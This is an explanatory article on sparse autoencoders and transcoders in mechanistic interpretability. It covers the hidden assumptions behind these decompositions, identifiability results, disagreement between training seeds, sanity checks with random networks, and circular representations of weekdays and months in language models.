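# Hidden assumptions in unsupervised decompositions of neural networks

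## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the claim that they need no hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts that a person can inspect. A transcoder is similar but imitates one component of the larger network. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its output. Both are called "unsupervised" because nobody gives them a list of concepts to look for. The underlying technique, dictionary learning, goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on natural images in the 1990s. It became popular for language models after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) used it to extract interpretable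 parts from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one axis per number. The individual numbers, or neurons, are often hard to interpret. In a small model, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

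A different unit is the direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each weighted by the strength of its concept. A "concept" here is anything the network represents or uses, whether or not any method finds it.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A reading along one concept's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping concept that is present, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as interference.

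Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show this. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only concept 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by each concept's direction entry by entry and adding the products gives readings of 2, −1 and −1 for the three concepts. The negative readings are interference, and replacing them with zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the corrected readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts are read at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). The scheme therefore works well only when concepts seldom occur together, which is what "sparse" means in this literature.

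In this example, the activation (2, 0) equals both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so we can't choose between the two accounts from the activation alone. Someone who prefers the account with fewer active concepts will choose 2d₁, and SAE training builds in that preference.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE starts from activations alone and has to find both the directions and the weights. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

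Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Decoder: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Loss: average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

Here x is an activation and i runs over the latents, the units of the SAE. The vector wᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent i, and the constant aᵢ shifts its threshold. ReLU, one of several encoder functions in use, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The result fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i is active on x. Each latent has a direction dᵢ in activation space, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents, which is usually far larger than the number of dimensions in activation space.

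The term ‖x − x̂‖² measures reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths of all active latents, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. The number λ sets how heavily that total counts. In the example above, both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ reconstruct (2, 0) without error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing all directions at length one.

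Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the originals.

Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions and for the units of the SAE. Whether a given unit matches a concept has to be tested, but the shared name makes it easy to assume that it does.

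### The transcoder

A transcoder keeps this architecture and changes the target. Transformer layers contain a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes in the activation at each token and computes a new vector from it. An SAE trained on either side of the MLP describes what goes in or what comes out. A transcoder receives the input x and has to predict the output y = MLP(x):

Prediction: ŷ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

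Loss: average over x of [ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The encoder is the same as before, but the weights wᵢ are now in the MLP's input space and the directions dᵢ are in its output space, so each latent links a pattern in the input to something the MLP adds to its output. Shi and colleagues class transcoders as functional replacements because they approximate a computation, whereas an SAE approximates the result of one.

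### Probes and activation swaps

The hypothesis-driven alternative begins with a named concept. To test whether a network represents the grammatical gender of nouns, a researcher collects sentences, labels each noun, records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. In the common linear case, the probe computes p = σ(v · x + c), where v is a learned direction, c a constant, and σ a function that turns the result into a probability. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probes in general give no causal evidence. A probe for gender can also detect only gender, or something that correlates with it in the labelled sentences.

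Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation by copying that activation from one input to another. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The Colosseum stands in the city of". She runs the network on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activation at one layer and one token. Then she runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, it depends on something in that activation. To choose the pair of sentences, the place of the swap and the output to watch, she has to guess what matters. The swap also carries over every other difference between the two activations, so how precisely the test identifies what changed the answer depends on how closely the two sentences match.

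### The claim of unsupervised discovery

Compared with these methods, SAEs are "unsupervised" in a narrow sense that is visible in their equations. The loss contains activations, the SAE's own parameters and λ, but no labels or list of concepts. Bricken and colleagues point out that it also leaves out the effect of a latent's direction on the model's output, so they could use that effect as a test afterwards.

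They argue that dictionary learning can discover things researchers don't expect, unlike "top-down" approaches, which look for what researchers do expect. Their example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents contained one latent for base64 strings, while a dictionary of 4,096 contained three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third followed no obvious rule at first, but turned out to respond to base64 strings that decode to ordinary readable text. Nobody on the team had thought to look for that distinction, which they would have had to do to train a probe for it.

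The wider evidence from 2023 was encouraging but uneven. One author scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which were which, on a scale that ended at 14. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated one latent, and removing that latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. But when the team trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights, its latents received a higher median score on the automated interpretability test than latents from the real model. Many of them each responded to one particular token, which made them trivial to describe. Interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence that a method has found what a network uses. Effects on the model's output are stronger evidence, because a model with shuffled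 weights cannot produce sensible effects.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, and explicitly claimed that dictionary learning, because it is unsupervised, can uncover abstractions that researchers "may not have predicted in advance". In their example, a prompt asked the model to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. The team noticed that one of the latents active just before the reply responded to texts about inner conflict and dilemmas. When they set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget.

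Templeton and colleagues also argued from the history of probing. Li and colleagues had searched Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, for directions that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here". They did not find them, which seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues then showed that the network did use directions, but for "the player to move" and "the opponent". Templeton and colleagues remark that "Dictionary learning wouldn't have made this assumption", which is a conjecture about what an SAE would have found. Their review of related work cites a study of SAEs on Othello-GPT among those that explored whether SAEs miss concepts researchers expect.

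The team behind the claim also ran a small comparison with probes. They built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to pick out latents, subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could interpret none of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. They concluded that latents may do better when examples are very few, but did not claim that probes fail in general. A more secure advantage of SAEs is that a single training run, though it takes a lot of compute, yields millions of directions, whereas each new probe can require a new set of labelled data.

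By 2026 these methods had become standard tools. Barez and colleagues count feature extraction with SAEs and transcoders among the mainstream approaches of mechanistic interpretability, but warn that many of the extracted latents may be non-causal or illusory. Zhao (2026) includes a section on SAEs in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a general theory of deep learning.

### What researchers decide before training

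The proponents stated their premises openly. Templeton and colleagues name the linear representation and superposition hypotheses as the basis of their approach, and present dictionary learning as the natural method for someone who believes them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders (2024)* likewise "proceeds from the theory" that language models have learned a representation with a particular structure, which the method tries to recover. To justify assuming sparsity, Bricken and colleagues cite a long-standing hypothesis that many of the factors behind natural data are sparse, and the few examples then known from language models. They also acknowledge that their one-layer model suited their approach, because its outputs depend almost linearly on the activations they decomposed.

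The team also avoided stronger dictionary learning algorithms because they worried that these might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An SAE resembles the network's own layers, so they expected its abilities to be similar. They said they were agnostic about whether networks consist of such directions at all or whether the directions are a convenient description after the fact. Both groups allow that some concepts may fill surfaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. Templeton and colleagues add that their loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and that there is no known way to tell whether they balanced error and sparsity correctly.

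Every SAE or transcoder needs a decision on at least six points before training starts. The two Anthropic studies settled them as follows.

| Choice | One-layer transformer, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the decomposition | Weighted sum of directions plus a constant | The same |
| Encoder function | Linear map, then ReLU | Linear map, then ReLU |
| Sparsity | Penalty on total strength, several values of λ | Penalty on total strength, λ = 5 |
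| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 latents | About 1, 4 and 34 million latents |
| Training data | 8 billion activations from the Pile, a public text collection | Activations from text only, without chat-formatted dialogue or images |
| Activation site | Neurons of the only MLP | Residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs, at the middle layer |

The teams chose some of these settings partly because of beliefs about the network. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected abstract concepts there. They chose the residual stream partly because training on it took less compute and partly because they suspected that networks spread single concepts over several layers. None of the six choices requires researchers to name a concept, as designing a probe does, but they do restrict what a latent can be and which activations it can come from. It is an open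 question whether these restrictions are hypotheses about the network, like the guess behind a probe, or merely the settings of an instrument.

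## Why activations alone do not determine a decomposition

The more the choices behind an SAE influence the result, the more reason there is to treat them as hypotheses rather than settings. Reasonable choices can lead to different results because activations have more than one sensible decomposition. An example in two dimensions shows why.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose a network writes two independent quantities, or sources, into a two-dimensional activation: s₁ along the horizontal axis and s₂ along the vertical axis. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of the activations is then

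p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the activations form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The coordinates along the new axes are

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new coordinates have the same joint density as the old ones, so they too are independent and normal. The same is true for every other rotation angle. Someone who has only the activations can't tell whether the network wrote s₁ and s₂ along the original axes or u₁ and u₂ along the diagonals. More data doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of the same density.

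Sparse sources make it possible to distinguish the original axes from the diagonals. Suppose that each source is exactly 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and normally distributed on the rest. Then 81 per cent of the activations are at the origin, 18 per cent lie on one of the two axes, and only 1 per cent lie anywhere else, so the activations form a cross along the original axes. An activation on one of the arms, at distance r from the origin, has one nonzero coordinate along the original axes, with strength r. Along the diagonals it has two, each with strength r/√2, for a total of about 1.41r. A penalty on total strength is therefore lower for the original axes.

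The penalty only helps if the sources are sparse. For the round cloud, the average total strength is the same at every angle, so minimising it selects nothing. For other sources, minimising it can select the wrong axes. If both sources are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activations fill a square, and the average total strength is lower along the diagonals. This is because both sources are strong at the corners of the square, where the total strength is 2 along the original axes but only 1.41 along the diagonals.

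| Distribution of each source | Average total strength, original axes | Average total strength, diagonal axes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Zero on 90 per cent of inputs, otherwise normal | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Even between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

These figures assume exact reconstruction, two perpendicular directions and strengths that can be negative. Linear independent component analysis assumes independent, non-normal sources instead of sparse ones, and Comon proved in 1994 that such sources can be recovered. This method would find the original axes of the square, but like the search for sparse sources, it would fail on the round cloud.

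### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied methods that try to recover the factors behind a set of images, such as the position or colour of an object. They call a representation "disentangled" if changing one factor changes only one coordinate of the representation.

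Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with joint density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). According to the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the range of z to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, and every coordinate of f(z) depends on every original factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j).

One can construct such a function by using the rotation again:

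1. Replace each factor by the probability that it is no larger than its current value. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn these into normal variables with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹.
3. Rotate the normal variables so that each new one mixes all the old ones. This leaves their distribution unchanged.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, step 1 leaves them unchanged. Step 2 then maps the point (0.50, 0.84) to (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation takes it to (0.71, 0.71), and step 4 gives (0.76, 0.76). If the second factor falls to 0.50 while the first stays the same, the result is (0.50, 0.50), so changing one factor moves both new coordinates. Every other angle that mixes the variables gives another function f, so there are infinitely many such functions.

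Suppose some process turns the factors z into images. A second process could start from f(z), convert it back to z and continue like the first. Both would produce the same distribution of images, so a method trained only on images would return the same representation in both cases. If that representation has one coordinate for each factor in z, each of its coordinates mixes all of the factors in f(z), so it can't be disentangled for both processes.

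Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be solved, since their theorem covers arbitrary processes and real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that the method needs an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit equally well, and that the data must suit this preference. The square in the earlier example shows what happens when the data don't suit it.

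They also tested how well existing preferences worked by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The experiment covered six methods for encouraging disentanglement, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets with known true factors. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. Without labels, the team could not reliably tell which models had succeeded, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

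### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs. It doesn't assume sparsity, and it excludes sources that are exactly 0 on most inputs, because a source that takes a single value with positive probability has no density. The functions f are also usually nonlinear, whereas an SAE's decoder can only add up directions. Assuming that activations are a weighted sum of sparse sources therefore already rules out most of the alternatives in the theorem.

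The reasoning behind it still applies to SAEs. SAE training receives only activations, so if two dictionaries have the same loss, the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made this connection in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* and looked for the sensitivity to training choices that Locatello and colleagues had found. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions, and then trained SAEs on the transformers' activations. To test an SAE, they replaced the activations with its reconstructions and counted how often the transformer still produced valid expressions.

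For SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, the average was 99.9 per cent without normalisation. It fell to 69 per cent when the team rescaled the inputs and the directions and added a learned offset, and to 0 when they rescaled the inputs and the reconstructions. SAEs with a penalty on total strength reached 33 per cent at best. None of these choices reflects an assumption about arithmetic. But the averages include badly tuned SAEs and measure reconstruction quality, not whether the latents match what the transformer uses.

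In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyzed SAEs and transcoders under the assumption that a network's concepts are linear, sparse and never negative. They approximated the loss by considering one concept at a time. They found that even under these assumptions, when there are more latents than concepts, many dictionaries reconstruct every concept perfectly, and in some of them no latent matches any concept. The result concerns reconstruction error alone, so a penalty on total activation strength could still favor some of these dictionaries over others.

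Training can also end at a suboptimal solution. In one example from Tang and colleagues, two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents. One latent responds to both concepts and has the direction (0.5, 0.5), while the other never becomes active. The error is larger than necessary, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. Tang and colleagues improved the recovery of concepts by tying some latents to directions known in advance. This requires already knowing a few of the concepts, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

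### When a dictionary is unique

Research on classical dictionary learning has produced conditions under which a decomposition is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, apart from the order and the signs of the directions. Suppose first that the directions are known and only the strengths are missing. Candès, Romberg and Tao showed in 2005 that sparse strengths are unique if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property:

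(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

Here z is a list of strengths and D is the matrix whose columns are the directions, so Dz is the sum of the directions weighted by those strengths. A small δ means the norm of Dz is close to the norm of z, which happens when the directions involved are nearly perpendicular. If z and z′ produce the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and for δ below 1 the left-hand inequality implies z = z′. The condition therefore has to hold for differences between sparse lists, which can involve twice as many directions as a single list.

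The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section satisfy this condition with δ = 0.5 if only one concept is present at a time. If two concepts can be present at once and strengths can be negative, the condition fails, because d₁ + d₂ and −d₃ are the same activation.

Nobody can check this condition for a whole SAE dictionary. With 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active at once, there are roughly 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They also drop the assumption that the directions are known. Their theorem concerns two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The two will have nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign, under four conditions:

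- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations with low error.
- Directions that occur together, or in two different activations, satisfy the inequality above.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
- The strengths of latents that are active together vary enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are active latents.

With everything else fixed, the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The team found an error in the original proof when they formalised it in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and had to tighten the condition on strengths. Agreement between runs is a weaker goal than recovering what the network uses, since two SAEs can agree on a wrong answer, though researchers can measure agreement without knowing the network's concepts.

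Nelson and colleagues measured it on Pythia-160M, a small public language model with 768-dimensional activations. They started from a standard TopK SAE, which keeps the 40 strongest latents, and made three successive changes.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Departure from right angles | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
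| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions added | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Encoder with several steps added | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The last column gives the latents active in both SAEs as a share of those active in either. For the standard SAE, 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had a counterpart active in the other.

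SAEs trained on real activations meet the conditions only partly. Their reconstruction error is well above zero for activations of length one, and their directions are only roughly perpendicular. A single latent that is active on every input would violate the condition on combinations. Nelson and colleagues argue informally that violations of the condition on strengths would be unusual. The SAE with the lowest error also had the least agreement. They attribute the imperfect agreement to the training process, because the same design gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data.

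*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy regardless of how the data were generated. If each of two sources still covers its full range while the other is off, dictionary learning can keep them apart whatever the angle between their directions. If at least one is always on and their directions are similar, it tends to merge them. Two strongly correlated sources can therefore remain separate as long as some inputs contain one at full strength without the other. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet such conditions on their training data but increasingly fail to meet them on data that differ from it. Since the conditions describe the optimum of the loss, meeting them shows that training came close to that optimum, not that the latents match the network's concepts.

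### The same data with different random seeds

One can directly test how much of a dictionary comes from the data by retraining the SAE and changing only its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with two SAEs of 32,768 latents each, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both were trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M.

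Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by directions both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the others. Two SAEs for the larger model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent of their latents.

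The unshared latents were on average harder to interpret, but many had a clear meaning. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE activated on fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was only about 0.1. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have seen the country-name latent.

These percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained. Earlier studies had found that SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty on total activation strength. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this penalty produces more overlap than TopK, and that overlap also increases with longer training and smaller dictionaries. Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that TopK SAEs are stable when compared by their directions. Nelson and colleagues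 reply that stable directions are not enough. They proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy with different active latents.

Two different dictionaries could also both be right. If a network has far more concepts than an SAE has latents, each run may find a different selection of real concepts. In the simplest version of this account, larger dictionaries should overlap more, since each would cover more of the same list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Larger dictionaries may overlap less because their additional latents go to rare concepts that are harder to learn reliably, and latents that were rarely active were less likely to be shared. Still, the result makes it difficult to treat any one dictionary as a complete inventory of the network. Paulo and Belrose instead recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

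### Networks with random weights

Another test is to train an SAE on the activations of a transformer with random weights. This transformer has learned nothing, so the SAE cannot find learned concepts in it. If the latents look as good as those from a trained transformer, their apparent quality does not depend on the transformer having learned anything.

The shuffled transformer of Bricken and colleagues was an early test of this kind. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reaches the general conclusion in its title. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that SAEs find spurious latents even in networks with no learned structure.

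A defender of SAEs can reply that activations keep some structure even when the weights are random. The transformer still receives ordinary text, and each token enters it as a different vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular tokens, as it did in the shuffled transformer. On this account, the latents correctly describe regularities in the text, and the mistake is to attribute those regularities to the network. Heap and colleagues first published their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title also shifts the emphasis from the SAEs to the scores.

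### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 and 131,072 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept its random initial directions throughout training, and the second kept its random encoder weights. In the third, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could turn by at most about 37 degrees.

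The comparison used several common measures, including explained variance, which measures reconstruction. For the probing score, the team found the latent that best separated texts with and without a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The following results are for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents.

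| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on an automated interpretability test, and the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these measures do not prove that an SAE has found a meaningful decomposition.

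Their headline comparison makes the restricted SAEs look somewhat better than they are, because it picks the best restricted version separately for each measure. The version that almost matched full training on probing did much worse on editing, and the one that matched it on editing did worse on probing. When the team repeated the training with three seeds, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

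The most successful restricted version is also less random than it sounds. The team calculated that the chance of a given concept's direction lying within reach of any of the random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match but not a partial one. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that point. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, so training can still move a direction much closer to a concept. Training could also change this version's encoder weights freely.

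The editing score itself may be part of the problem. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with random directions explained none of the variance and had a probing score at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A measure with such a small range can hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones. This supports the team's own view that the results discredit the current evaluations rather than SAEs themselves.

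### Assumptions that are needed and assumptions that are wrong

The rotation argument applies to any network, so it is not evidence against linearity or sparsity in particular. It implies only that some assumption is needed to choose a solution. Showing that these assumptions are wrong requires evidence about the network. Disagreement between seeds is ambiguous evidence because the activations may allow several equally good dictionaries, training may have stopped short of the best one, or the network's concepts may not have the assumed form.

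Artificial data can separate these explanations because the experimenter chooses the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, of which 20 were active on average. The assumptions of linearity and sparsity were therefore correct by construction, and each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and L0. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3, even though it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. The success of TopK shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so false assumptions about the data did not cause the BatchTopK SAE's failure.

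Sparsity and linearity did not guarantee that even TopK would recover the directions. When some directions were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and three other designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance and recovered mostly the common directions.

In the artificial data that Nelson and colleagues used, by contrast, one assumption was wrong. A standard TopK SAE allows only positive strengths, but the strengths in the data could be positive or negative. The average similarity between matched directions from two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.94 when the team allowed negative strengths and changed nothing else. The same change also increased agreement between runs on Pythia-160M, but it slightly worsened the reconstruction. It is therefore unclear whether the real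 network uses both signs or the change merely makes training more repeatable.

Nobody has a list of a real network's true concepts to check against, so a wrong assumption is harder to recognise. One assumption that may be wrong is that every concept lies along a single direction. Paulo and Belrose mention that some concepts may not, which could make SAEs trained from different seeds disagree even with perfect training. If a concept's values form a circle, an SAE has to cover the circle with several directions. Two SAEs can place these directions at different points and reconstruct the circle equally well.

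## Linearity and concepts that lie on curves

The days of the week are the best-studied example of a concept whose values form a circle. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used such circles to question the linear representation hypothesis's claim that each concept lies along a single line. They allowed a concept to occupy several dimensions but kept the hypothesis's other claim, that an activation is a sum of a few concepts.

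A circle spans two dimensions, but so do two unrelated concepts that each lie on their own line. To tell these cases apart, the team calls a representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while different breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle can't be split into independent parts because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.62 leaves only 0.78 and −0.78 as possible vertical coordinates, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

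### Why seven latents cost less than a plane

Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart, and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). An SAE could use four latents, one for each half of the two axes, since the strengths of standard latents can't be negative. It could also use seven latents, each pointing at one day. For Tuesday, the two codes are:

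Axis code: 0.62 · (1, 0) + 0.78 · (0, 1), with a total strength of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40

Day code: 1 · (0.62, 0.78), with a total strength of 1

Both codes reconstruct Tuesday equally well, but the sparsity penalty is 1.40λ for the axis code and λ for the day code. Averaged over the seven days, the axis code uses 1.86 active latents with a total strength of 1.27, while the day code uses one active latent with a strength of 1. Training therefore favours the day code whether it penalises total strength or limits the number of active latents. The day code needs three more latents, but this matters little in a dictionary of tens of thousands.

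A ReLU encoder can compute the day code. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday's activation and 0.62 for Monday's or Wednesday's. If the encoder weights are 2.66 times Tuesday's direction and the bias is −1.66, the latent has strength 1 on Tuesday and 0 on every other day.

The resulting dictionary has a latent for Monday, a latent for Tuesday and so on. Each description is correct, but the list doesn't show that the days lie on a circle. The order of the days remains only in the angles between the latents' directions, whose cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

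### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used these angles to find the circles. They worked with existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B, a larger public model. Their method has three steps:

1. Group latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. In the simplest version, every pair above a threshold is linked, and each connected set of latents forms a cluster. In the weekday example, a threshold of 0.5 links each day to its two neighbours, which joins all seven.
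2. Reconstruct the activations from the latents of one cluster alone.
3. Plot these reconstructions along the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes that don't reduce to separate lines.

The team found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Each cluster also varied in overall strength, so they describe the full shape as closer to a cone. When they automatically scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters for how hard each was to reduce, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

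### Whether the network computes with the circle

A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays, but the model solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29, and both did much better on months.

Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on the circle in these two models. They trained a probe to map the activation at the starting day, numbered α, to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the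 circle in Mistral 7B and found that the answer depended on the angle.

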